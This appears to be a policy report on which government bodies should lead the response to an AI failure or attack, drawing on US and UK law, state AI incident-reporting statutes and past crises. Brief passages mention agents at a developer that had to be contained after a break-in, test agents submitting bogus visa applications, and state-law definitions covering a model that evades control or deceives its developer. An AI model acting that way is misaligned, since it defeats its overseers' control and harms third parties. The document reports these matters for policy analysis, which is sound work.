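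Outside these areas, the Posse Comitatus Act bars the military from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The act dates from the end of Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when federal troops enforced the law in the defeated southern states, according to the National Constitution Center's *Explaining the two historical acts in the National Guard controversy*. Courts have generally taken the act to rule out searches, seizures and arrests, according to the Congressional Research Service. A Cyber Command team could probably help a hospital restore its records at the hospital's request, but it could not raid the supplier's offices for evidence.

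The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops against rebellion or when ordinary means of enforcing the law have failed. A faulty model is not an insurrection, but the Act might become relevant around hour 72 if late wages led to riots that the police could not control. Even then, troops would only help restore order.

A recent Supreme Court ruling, *Trump v. Illinois*, has made the limits less certain. The president had tried to call up the National Guard, the part-time forces that governors normally command, under a law other than the Insurrection Act. The court held that he probably had to show first that the regular military could not enforce the law, and it called the circumstances in which the military may do so "exceptional" (JD Supra, *Supreme Court Sides Against Trump Administration on National Guard Deployment*). Stanford Law School's *Redefining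 Executive Force After Trump v. Illinois* (2026) warns that the ruling may encourage presidents to send active-duty troops under the Insurrection Act instead. Just Security agrees that presidents can still do this but thinks the court's reasoning makes it harder. Croner (2026), in *Presidential Discretion and the Insurrection Act*, expects the courts to settle what the Act means, because Congress seems unwilling to restrain the president.

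### The case for each side

One argument for having security agencies lead is speed. Cyber Command's budget request for AI in cyber operations rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). The command wants tools that detect and respond to threats faster than people can alone. But Congress may not grant the full sum, and software that detects hackers would not fix a faulty prescribing assistant.

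Expertise is also a limited reason to put the military or intelligence agencies in charge. NSA and Cyber Command staff know a great deal about intruders, but the supplier's engineers know more about the model. A civilian lead can also draw on military and intelligence expertise. NSPM-11 orders the NSA's AI Security Center to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and starts work on a reserve of outside AI experts who could help the government.

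Secrecy and deterrence are stronger reasons for the military or an intelligence agency to lead when there is a real attacker. An intelligence agency can act on classified findings at once, while a civilian lead may have to wait for its staff to get clearance to read them. A visible military response might also discourage the next attack.

Civilian leadership makes it easier to hold someone to account, because a health secretary can testify in public about most of what she did. It also makes victims more likely to cooperate, since a hospital may hesitate to give a spy agency access to patient records. Suppliers may be cautious too. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and Anthropic has fought the Pentagon in court over being labelled a supply chain risk. A company facing such penalties might consult its lawyers before telling the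 military that its update had failed.

The most serious danger of putting the military or intelligence agencies in charge is that officials could treat an accident as an attack. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. The FBI traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli hacker who had coached them. Investigators had time to find this out, but they might have much less if patients were dying and an AI model had hidden the intruder's route.

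### The invented emergency as an accident and as an attack

The table applies each argument to two versions of the case. In the first, the supplier's tests missed a bug and the intruder had nothing to do with it. In the second, a foreign intelligence service altered the update.

| Argument | If it was an accident | If it was an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The supplier can restore the old version before a military team learns how the model works | Security agencies could block an intruder who still has access, but the supplier still has to repair the model |
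| Skill | The supplier's engineers matter most | The NSA and Cyber Command can recognise foreign hackers' methods |
| Secrecy | Does harm, because hospitals need to know which doses to check | Protects sources, but hospitals still need the warning |
| Deterrence | There is nobody to deter | Needs proof, and can wait until patients are safe |
| Accountability | The health secretary and the supplier can explain events in public | Lawmakers would hear some of the evidence only in closed sessions |
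| Trust | A supplier may admit a mistake more readily to a civilian agency | Companies may welcome military help, though their foreign customers may not |
| Openness | A full public account helps other suppliers avoid the same bug | Officials can publish signs of the intrusion without revealing how they identified the culprit |
| Escalation | A false accusation could start a conflict over a software error | Officials could still blame the wrong country or respond too forcefully |

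The security agencies have a strong case for leading the work against the attacker if the emergency was an attack, but a weak case for leading if it was an accident. The rest of the response is much the same either way, because officials still have to find the affected patients, get payments moving and decide when the supplier should restore the old version. PPD-41 already separates investigating an attacker from helping the victims, so officials can bring in the military without putting it in charge of hospitals.

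These jobs can conflict. Cyber Command might want to leave the altered model running for a few hours to watch the intruder, while doctors want it off immediately. A civilian official responsible for the patients should normally be able to have it turned off, unless the president decides otherwise. That could change if the attack came during a war and protecting military supplies was urgent.

### What evidence should change the lead?

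Finding an intruder does not prove that the intruder caused the harm. Engineers could test this by rebuilding the update from files the intruder could not have reached. If the rebuilt update gives the same wrong doses, a bug is the more likely cause. The result might not be conclusive, because training a model twice does not produce exactly the same model.

Identifying the intruder is even harder. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics planted code that resembled North Korea's, but the US government later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Technical traces therefore need support from other evidence, such as intercepted messages or payment records, and preferably from a second agency that independently reached the same conclusion.

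The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case because the intrusion was real but the remedy was for OpenAI to contain its own agents. The military would have been the wrong organisation to lead the response.

How much proof officials need should depend on how easily they can undo the action. Reasonable suspicion is enough to disconnect a model from a military network, since officials can reconnect it later. Retaliating against another country calls for high confidence and a decision by the head of government.

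The security agencies should take over the whole response only if there is good evidence that someone deliberately caused the harm and the next step is urgent and one that only they have the power or ability to take. If only the first condition is met, the FBI or an intelligence agency can lead the investigation while the civilian lead stays in place. The hand-over should be in writing, like the one at the Iranian Embassy, and should specify the task and when it ends. Officials could borrow the 72-hour review from the American rules on immediate military help. The health department should keep responsibility for patients and public warnings throughout.

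### When an intelligence chief coordinates AI policy

With Jay Clayton's appointment to lead the Super Intelligence Force, an intelligence chief will be involved in AI shocks before anyone has evidence of an attack. The force coordinates federal AI policy but cannot give agencies orders. DiMolfetta reports that Clayton will lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. This is unusual in the United States, where the 1947 law that created the CIA denied it police and internal security functions, but Clayton's new role does not give the intelligence agencies those powers.

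Clayton has described AI as a "national security issue", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He also told the Wall Street Journal that the president wanted the Force to keep the United States ahead, and that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). In an emergency, this priority could conflict with a health regulator's wish to withdraw a leading American model. Clayton might reasonably argue that public trust in American AI depends on dealing with failures quickly, but he would also be weighing the goal of keeping the United States ahead, which the regulator does not have.

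His record so far doesn't suggest that he will be soft on companies. In an interview described in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he said developers were responsible when their products hacked websites. He said that after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, the government told the company to help the affected organisations and patch their systems. He also said the Force was considering mandatory incident reports. He has no background in the technology industry, but has chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and led federal prosecutors in Manhattan, so he has more experience of regulating companies than most intelligence chiefs. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported mostly positive reviews in Washington after his first two weeks, which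 is too early to judge how he would handle an emergency.

The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which includes the FBI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, the Force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors may have to notify the department's task force before they open an AI investigation, which could stop two offices from pursuing the same company in conflicting ways. The link between the two groups could also make a supplier more cautious in an emergency, if its engineers feared that what they told Clayton's staff would reach prosecutors.

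On 3 December, members of the Force met the companies that had signed the September accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps might prevent some emergencies, but they do not establish whether a supplier should call Clayton, CISA or the FBI when one begins.

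Britain also keeps much of its cyber expertise inside an intelligence agency, since the NCSC is part of GCHQ. But the NCSC publishes advice and works with victims under its own name, while the sector departments keep the lead. Clayton could divide the work in a similar way. His staff would assess the intelligence and pass it on quickly, the health department would warn hospitals, and CISA would help the hospitals repair their systems.

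## What is left to states, regions and local authorities?

Most emergency systems work from the bottom up. When a river floods a town, the town's fire crews and police respond first. If they can't cope, they ask the county for help, the county asks the state, and the state asks its neighbours and then the national government. The lower level of government usually stays in charge, and the higher level sends people, equipment or money.

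Local response works for floods because local crews know which residents cannot climb stairs, and because the next county is probably dry and can lend its boats. An AI emergency may hit every county at the same time. In the hypothetical emergency, hospitals all over the country give wrong doses on the same night, so everyone needs the same help at once. Each county sees only a few cases, and the supplier may be in another state or country.

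Local bodies would still do most of the work with patients and households, but they would also need to know which version of the model was faulty and need somebody to get the supplier to withdraw it. They are well practised in asking the next level up for sandbags and generators, but not for a software repair.

### How an American state gets help

A governor can declare a state emergency, which frees money, speeds up decisions and makes it easier to use the National Guard. In some states the declaration also gives the governor power over private companies. California's emergency law names cyberterrorism as a possible ground for a declaration and lets the governor commandeer private property. Several leading AI developers are based there, so California's governor might have more direct legal power over a supplier than most federal officials. But the danger has to be to people or property within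 California, and no governor has tried to use these powers on an AI company. The company would probably argue that one state cannot control a service the whole country uses. Governors of other states would have little power over a company based in California, even if their own residents were at risk.

States also lend each other staff and equipment under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996 and every state has joined. The governor requesting help first declares an emergency. Visiting teams then work under the direction of the requesting state, so it is clear who leads. However, a state can keep whatever it needs for itself, and if all 50 states have the same faulty model, few will have cyber specialists to spare.

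To get a federal declaration under the Stafford Act, the governor has to ask the president and show that the state cannot cope alone. For much of the aid, FEMA compares the cost of the damage with the state's population. A faulty AI model destroys few roads or buildings, so this measure would understate the harm. If one product had failed in every state, the president would have a reasonable argument for acting without a request.

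### Washington hands more work to the states

In March 2025 President Trump signed an order making it federal policy for states, local governments and individuals to play a larger part in preparedness. The order lists cyber attacks, wildfires and hurricanes among the risks they should address.

The administration has since abandoned its goal of eliminating FEMA, according to David Richardson, who ran the agency for part of 2025 and worked to eliminate it (Hersher 2026, *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*). But it is still moving work to the states. A council that Trump appointed said in a May 2026 report that states and local governments should lead disaster response. In October FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, told state officials that every state needed enough money in reserve to start recovering without waiting for a federal declaration, according to Politico reporting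 cited in Common Dreams' *'Batshit Insane'*.

Hamilton is right that a state that can start work on the first day will help its residents sooner than one that waits for federal approval, and that federal money can weaken a state's reasons to save. But the states are far from ready. Texas expects to pay $37 million of the $1.9 billion it has budgeted for emergency response in 2027, about 2 per cent, and federal funds cover the rest, according to Texas Public Radio's *FEMA won’t help Texans after July 2026 floods* (2026). Common Dreams, a left-wing outlet hostile to the policy, quotes FEMA's finding that state disaster agencies are "typically understaffed and underfunded".

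FEMA is shrinking at the same time. More than 4,300 employees left in the 2025 fiscal year and another 2,500 had left by May 2026, according to government auditors cited in UA.News' *Trump administration considers reducing FEMA centralization*. Some FEMA officials have also proposed closing several offices that work on resilience, though it is not publicly known whether Hamilton will agree.

Federal aid has also become less predictable. Public News Service's *Colorado extreme weather survivor urges new Congress to act* (2026), citing Politico, reports that over his first year back in office the president approved 23 per cent of disaster requests from Democratic-led states and 89 per cent from states with a Republican governor and two Republican senators. An Associated Press analysis in Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026) found a similar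 pattern and slower approvals. The percentages don't account for how severe each disaster was, and Republican-led Texas has had refusals too, including one from FEMA in October for aid to individuals after the July floods. Even so, a governor planning for an AI shock could not count on quick approval.

Moving responsibility to the states is easier to defend for floods than for AI. Texas can build up a reserve and train more rescue crews for floods, but it can do little to prepare for a fault in a model that a company in another state maintains. If all 50 states tried to hire experts on foundation models, they would be competing for the same few people.

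### State laws with their own reporting channels

States have nevertheless moved ahead of Congress on the problem of finding out that something has gone wrong. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An early version would have sent the reports to the state attorney general, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

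New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use much of the same language. The table compares the three, drawing on IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
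| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened | 72 hours, counted in the same way |
| If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same |
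| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and Illinois chose emergency agencies, while New York placed its office inside a financial regulator. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had given a role to the state's emergency services division, which could see developers' safety protocols and would have received audit reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A specialist office may understand the reports better, but an emergency agency is more likely to have staff on duty at night who know how to reach hospitals.

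From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will need a current disclosure statement to operate a covered model in Illinois, and the statement must name points of contact. Independent auditors will also have to check these companies each year from 2028.

The definition of an incident is narrower than it sounds. In all three states it covers four situations:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person is hurt or dies as a result.
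- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed what would be a serious crime or a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing injury or death.
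- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A tampered update that led to wrong doses would fit the first situation if the intruder had changed the weights. An ordinary bug that led to the same doses would probably fit none of the situations, however many patients it harmed. So the duty to report depends on the cause, which nobody knows in the first hours. The Hugging Face break-in might also have fallen outside the definition. It apparently injured nobody, so it would have qualified only if OpenAI's agents had deceived their developer in the way the fourth situation describes.

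The reporting rules in the three laws do not require a state to notify the federal government. Under California's SB 53, the emergency office or the attorney general "may" send reports to the federal government. New York leaves the choice to its office, which can consider how severe the incident is and whether other agencies need to coordinate. An engrossed version of the Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also uses "may". California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cyber security, public safety and national security when they pass on a report. That precaution is sensible for routine reports, but in the middle of the night it might lead a junior official to wait for a lawyer.

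All three laws also let a developer meet the state duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state has recognised one. New York would still get a copy of each report. SB 53 doesn't require copies, so California could be unaware of incidents that developers reported only to a federal body.

### The fight over pre-emption

Federal attempts to pre-empt, or displace, state AI laws have mostly failed so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

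The most important bill for emergencies is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum standard, so that states could keep stronger rules but not weaker ones. She has not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, but Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

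The industry argues that companies need one standard. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned that states might define AI products differently and that small firms would bear the highest costs. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wanted states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. He objected to a proposed three-year block on state laws because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The National Governors Association took largely the same position as Fiefia in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

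Lawyers disagree on how serious the patchwork of state laws is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to act as a national standard, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as another unique state standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's view is more convincing for compliance departments, which probably care most about the overlap in definitions, but the differences in deadlines and recipients matter more to emergency managers. A developer should not have to write separate reports for three states during an incident. But if a federal law abolished the state reporting channels before a federal channel was working, nobody would have a right to be told about an incident.

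California and Illinois have already restricted local regulation of frontier AI. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois law bars municipalities from regulating frontier models.

### Local resilience forums and the devolved governments

Britain also starts from the local level. Local resilience forums bring together the emergency services, councils, health bodies and others to plan for emergencies. England has 38 and Wales has four, each covering a police force area. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires the main members to assess risks, make plans and warn the public. Utilities and transport companies have lighter duties to cooperate and share information. AI suppliers have neither set of duties, so a forum cannot require one to attend or answer questions.

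A forum has no legal power over its members. During an emergency, they form a strategic coordinating group, often chaired by a senior police officer, and a government liaison officer connects the group with Whitehall. In the invented emergency, dozens of these groups would each ask Whitehall which version of the model was safe. Forums base their local risk lists partly on the national assessment, which describes AI as a slow pressure, so they have little reason to plan for a sudden AI failure. Their plans for hospital computer failures or power cuts would still help.

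Scotland plans through regional partnerships, and the Scottish Government has its own crisis room. Scottish ministers would answer for patients in Scottish hospitals but would depend on the UK government to deal with the supplier's other customers, because banking, defence and national security are matters for UK ministers. If UK ministers used their emergency powers under the 2004 Act, they would have to arrange for an emergency coordinator in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland if the regulations applied there, and one in each affected region of England. Each coordinator would be a useful local contact, but might also be another person with a claim to be in charge.

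### Germany's rule for disasters that cross state lines

Germany leaves peacetime disaster response to its 16 states, while the federal government is responsible for protecting civilians in war. But under the constitution, if a natural disaster or a very serious accident endangers more than one state, the federal government can instruct states to lend police to one another and can send the armed forces to help. It must end these measures if the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, demands it.

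Germany's federal government can act on its own once several states are in danger, whereas American governors have to ask for federal help. An AI shock would meet Germany's geographical test almost immediately, though government lawyers would have to argue that a software failure counts as a serious accident. Police and soldiers would still be the wrong kind of help for a hospital with a faulty AI prescribing assistant.

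### A phone call at two in the morning

Suppose it is late January 2027, and all three American state laws are in force. A developer in San Francisco discovers at 11 p.m. that someone has altered the weights of a model that hospitals use nationwide. A patient in Ohio is already hurt and others are in danger. The developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, and at 2 a.m. it calls California's Office of Emergency Services.

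| Who should know | Rule | Is anyone obliged to tell them? |
|---|---|---|
| An appropriate authority | The 24-hour rule in all three laws | Yes, but the developer chooses which one |
| New York's AI office | RAISE Act | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | SB 315 | Yes, within 72 hours |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | Yes, but the full report can take 15 days |
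| California's governor | SB 53 | No, officials may pass the report on |
| The federal government | All three laws | No, officials may pass the report on |
| Ohio and the other 46 states | None of the three laws | No |

The duty officer in California must make sure somebody reviews the report, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the review. A sensible officer would call CISA and the FBI at once, because PPD-41 makes CISA responsible for helping victims and the FBI responsible for finding the intruder. CISA could then warn hospitals in other states. The officer would rely on judgement and a good contact list, since SB 53 doesn't specify which federal office to call.

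If the developer had called the FBI first, California might not have heard from the developer for two weeks. If the cause had been a bug, the developer would probably not have had to report to any of the three states. Ohio's health department would then have depended on Ohio hospitals to notice the wrong doses, and on someone at the department to wonder whether other states were seeing them too.

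## What happened in past crises when the lead was disputed?

American and British officials disputed who was in charge in several emergencies unrelated to AI. After most of them, auditors, legislators or independent commissions questioned the people involved. Their findings help separate the harm these disputes caused from harm with other causes, which was often larger.

### The anthrax letters, 2001

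In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. Under the federal terrorism rules of the time, the FBI led the criminal investigation and FEMA coordinated help for victims. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency that knew most about the disease, had a supporting role.

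Police1 quotes Julie Gerberding, then a senior CDC scientist, as saying that officials decided early on that the CDC should not be the main source of public information, partly because of a criminal investigation. She said it soon became clear that the public needed to hear from the agency, but by then it was "in a reactive state".

Some CDC officials made a stronger complaint in The Nation's *The Anthrax Fumble*, saying the FBI had frozen them out of the investigation. The magazine blamed the FBI's protectiveness of its territory for putting workers at risk. The official evidence supports only part of this. Postal managers knew that contaminated letters had passed through their buildings, but they relied on public health officials, who underestimated the danger from sealed envelopes. According to California Healthline's *U.S. Postal Service Underestimated Risks of Anthrax Attacks, GAO Finds*,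 the managers closed sorting centres in New Jersey and Washington only after the CDC confirmed that several workers had anthrax. Two men from the Washington centre died. Workers there had started antibiotics six days after Senate staff.

The worst mistake was therefore scientific, and the CDC might have made it even if it had been in charge. The agency might have corrected the mistake sooner if it had been in closer contact with the investigators, but that is hard to prove.

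Local and state health officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that earlier planning and exercises had helped them respond quickly, but that they had not expected to need so much coordination with other responders (*Bioterrorism*, 2003). The CDC later created an emergency operations centre and an office for terrorism preparedness, but responsibility remained split. When GAO examined anthrax testing in 2005, the Department of Homeland Security replied that it was responsible for overall coordination and that the environment agency and the health department had the lead roles in the response.

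### Hurricane Katrina, 2005

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, a few months after a new National Response Plan took full effect. Under the Stafford Act, after a disaster declaration, the president appoints a Federal Coordinating Officer to organise federal help in a state. The plan added a Principal Federal Official, chosen by the Secretary of Homeland Security, as "the lead federal official". The Principal Federal Official could coordinate the Federal Coordinating Officer's work but could not give that officer orders.

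*Failures in National Response Plan* reports that the Senate committee that investigated the response found that the plan did not clearly separate the two jobs. Alabama's emergency chief told the senators that Louisiana had "two people in charge". The department had been warned about the problem when an exercise that April, involving 27 federal departments, produced the same confusion, but officials had done little about it.

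Senior officials also broke the plan's rules. A Principal Federal Official was supposed to give up all other duties, but Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff appointed Michael Brown to the role while Brown kept running FEMA. Brown had not taken the required training either.

In Louisiana, state officials knew so little about unified command that they hired consultants two days after Hurricane Katrina to teach it to them. Federal and state managers did not agree on their first joint priorities until 11 September, or on a joint action plan until 14 September, 16 days after landfall. In the meantime, state and local officials asked everyone they could think of for help. William Lokey, the Federal Coordinating Officer in Louisiana, said this led to many duplicated requests and gaps.

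The plan also put the Homeland Security and Justice departments jointly in charge of public safety without dividing the work, which contributed to the late arrival of federal law enforcement. Officials had almost finished another part of the plan, a list of supplies to send automatically after a catastrophe, but the Pentagon withheld its agreement because of a dispute about reimbursement for medical care. The departments resolved the dispute about eight days after landfall.

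Troops in the disaster area also had separate commanders. Governors controlled the National Guard, while an army general, Russel Honoré, led the active-duty forces. Louisiana's governor rejected a White House proposal to put both under one officer who would answer to her and the president. *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of the House inquiry, lists the separate commands among the problems of the response.

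During Hurricane Katrina, Mississippi had the same federal plan as Louisiana, and its officials believed they had a working unified command after two or three days of chaos. FEMA's coordinator there, William Carwile, had built a close relationship with the state's emergency chief before landfall, and many local responders had trained in the system. The comparison is imperfect because Mississippi did not have a major city under water, but it suggests that training and trust can make up for a badly written rule.

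About three weeks after replacing Brown, Coast Guard Admiral Thad Allen also became Federal Coordinating Officer for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama. Having a single lead for the region removed the ambiguity and helped Louisiana, but Carwile complained that it damaged the arrangement in Mississippi, because Allen had paid the state no attention until then.

The GAO concluded that the failure to put one official in charge of the federal response to Hurricane Katrina had made matters worse, according to WUNC's *Fragmented Government Slowed Katrina Response* (2006). In 2006 Congress strengthened FEMA within the Department of Homeland Security, and it later barred the use of federal funds for a Principal Federal Official in Stafford Act disasters. President Bush had asked Congress to consider a broader role for the armed forces, perhaps even as lead agency, which *The Department of Defense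 as Lead Federal Agency* examines. Congress did not give the military the lead, but a later law made it normal for one officer to command both federal and National Guard troops in a disaster, with the consent of the governor and the president.

### Northern Rock, 2007

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, relied heavily on borrowing from other banks, which cut their lending in August 2007. Three authorities shared responsibility for such a crisis. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks, the Bank of England could make emergency loans, and the Treasury had to authorise any rescue and account for it to Parliament.

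According to Mayes and Wood's *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*, it was clear on Monday 10 September that Northern Rock would need an emergency loan. The authorities planned to announce it a week later, but the BBC reported it on Thursday evening. Customers queued outside branches and withdrew £4.6 billion over the next few days. The queues ended after the Treasury promised on 17 September to guarantee deposits, which had not been part of the plan.

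The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* concluded that the authorities and the bank should have finalised and announced the loan within hours, not days, and that officials should have planned the guarantee in advance. The committee found no "clear leadership structure" but advised against abolishing the three-way arrangement.

In a 2004 exercise, three years before the run on Northern Rock, UK officials found that they had not worked out how to deal with a large insolvent bank or who would do it, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). The Treasury did not treat the problem as a priority because the economy was doing well.

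There was also a dispute about who should find a buyer. The Treasury's lawyers advised it not to do the directors' job, so it left the search to Northern Rock. UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) notes that the Treasury still regarded the bank as in charge of the search while the public money at risk kept growing. In the five months before nationalisation, the bank issued over £1.8 billion of a type of mortgage that could be worth up to 125 per cent of a home's value, though it had promised about £1 billion of this before the crisis.

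The same three authorities did much better a year later. On 27 September 2008 the FSA decided that another lender, Bradford & Bingley, could no longer take deposits, and by the 29th a competitor had bought its savings accounts and branches. The National Audit Office credits the better result to the authorities' earlier monitoring, their experience with Northern Rock and a new law that let the Treasury take over or transfer a failing bank. This is good evidence that legal powers and preparation can matter more than reorganising the authorities, although Bradford & Bingley also had more stable funding than Northern Rock.

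The Treasury Committee called the government's first proposed reforms largely cosmetic. The committee said it was still unclear who would have executive authority in a crisis, according to MPA's *Treasury calls for clearer responsibilities*. Parliament later abolished the FSA and put the Bank of England in charge of handling failing banks.

HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding on financial crisis management* (2025), which sets out the current rule, gives the Bank of England "primary operational responsibility", but only the Chancellor and the Treasury can decide to use public money. The Bank must notify the Treasury of any material risk to public funds, however small the sum. The Treasury can then order the Bank to take certain actions if the threat to financial stability is serious enough, but it cannot overrule the Bank's supervisory decisions. Both bodies therefore know in advance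 which event changes their relationship and who makes the final decision about money.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil leaked from BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The national oil spill plan was reasonably clear about who led. Under the plan, the Coast Guard directs the response in coastal waters, the responsible company pays for the work and does much of it, and the affected states join a unified command. Allen, by then head of the Coast Guard, became National Incident Commander on 1 May.

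State and local politicians challenged the Coast Guard's lead in the response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The national commission that President Obama appointed to investigate the spill found that many of them were used to hurricanes, in which states lead and the federal government supports them. They resented a system that put the Coast Guard in charge and relied on the company that had caused the damage. Coast Guard officers sometimes placed floating barriers where local politicians wanted them, even if the barriers were of little use there.

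Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, pushed for long sand barriers offshore. Federal experts doubted that contractors could build them in time, but Allen approved part of the project, and BP agreed to provide $360 million. According to the commission, the barriers caught about 1,000 of the nearly five million barrels of oil that had leaked. The dispute over who was in charge thus led to an expensive decision that the technical advice did not support.

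The government also struggled to persuade people that it was in charge of stopping the leak. BP had the specialised ships, the underwater robots and most of the engineers who knew the well. For weeks officials repeated an estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, less than a tenth of the actual flow. Federal scientists gradually became able to challenge BP's plans, and by July the government was making the important decisions about closing the well. The government had the legal authority to direct BP from the start, but it needed time to acquire the knowledge to use that authority.

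The commission recommended involving states and local governments more closely in planning for spills. Oil companies built equipment for capping deep wells and kept it ready. The Coast Guard remained the lead for spills at sea.

### Covid-19 in the United States, 2020

Under a 2006 law, the health secretary leads the federal public health and medical response to an emergency. But in January 2020, agencies inside his department disagreed about who should look after Americans flown home from Wuhan to a military base in California. Some treated the operation as a repatriation and others as a quarantine, which would be led by different agencies. The GAO later found that the confusion had put the passengers, federal staff and nearby communities at risk.

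Leadership of the federal COVID-19 response changed repeatedly in early 2020. Health Secretary Alex Azar chaired the White House task force until Vice President Mike Pence took over in late February. The federal response plan dated 13 March still named the health department as lead agency, but within a week the White House had put FEMA in charge of operations.

FEMA had regional offices, experience moving supplies and established contacts with state governments, all good reasons to involve it. But its staff took over during a shortage of masks and ventilators, using a plan written for a different lead agency. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later found that FEMA's data on the supplies states had requested was unreliable.

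Handing the work back was also difficult. In September 2020, as responsibility for supplies was moving back to the health department, the GAO recommended that both departments immediately write down who would do what. They disagreed, arguing that they had already done much of the necessary work. In January 2022, the GAO added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of government activities at high risk of failure.

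Congress then created a White House office for pandemic policy. Auditors documented confusion about supplies but could not isolate its effect on deaths, because state decisions, the shortage of tests and the virus itself also mattered. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's criticism of planning by a single department has a similar limit.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

On 7 May 2021, hackers locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline to protect its control systems. Several agencies had a claim to handle the incident. The Energy Department dealt with fuel supply. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of Homeland Security, regulated pipeline security, while an agency in the Transportation Department regulated pipeline safety. The FBI and CISA had their usual roles under PPD-41.

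Colonial Pipeline chose to call the FBI, which brought in CISA. Four days after the attack, CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators that Colonial had not contacted his agency directly, and that he didn't think it would have if the FBI hadn't brought CISA in. CISA was still waiting for technical details that could help it protect other companies. No rule required Colonial to report to CISA.

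After the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, the White House chose the lead agency based on the attack's effect on fuel supplies. It put the Energy Department in charge of the federal response, while the FBI pursued the hackers. This arrangement worked fairly well. Agencies quickly relaxed the rules on truck drivers' hours and fuel standards, and Colonial restarted the pipeline on 12 May. By then, many filling stations had run out of fuel, partly because drivers had rushed to fill up.

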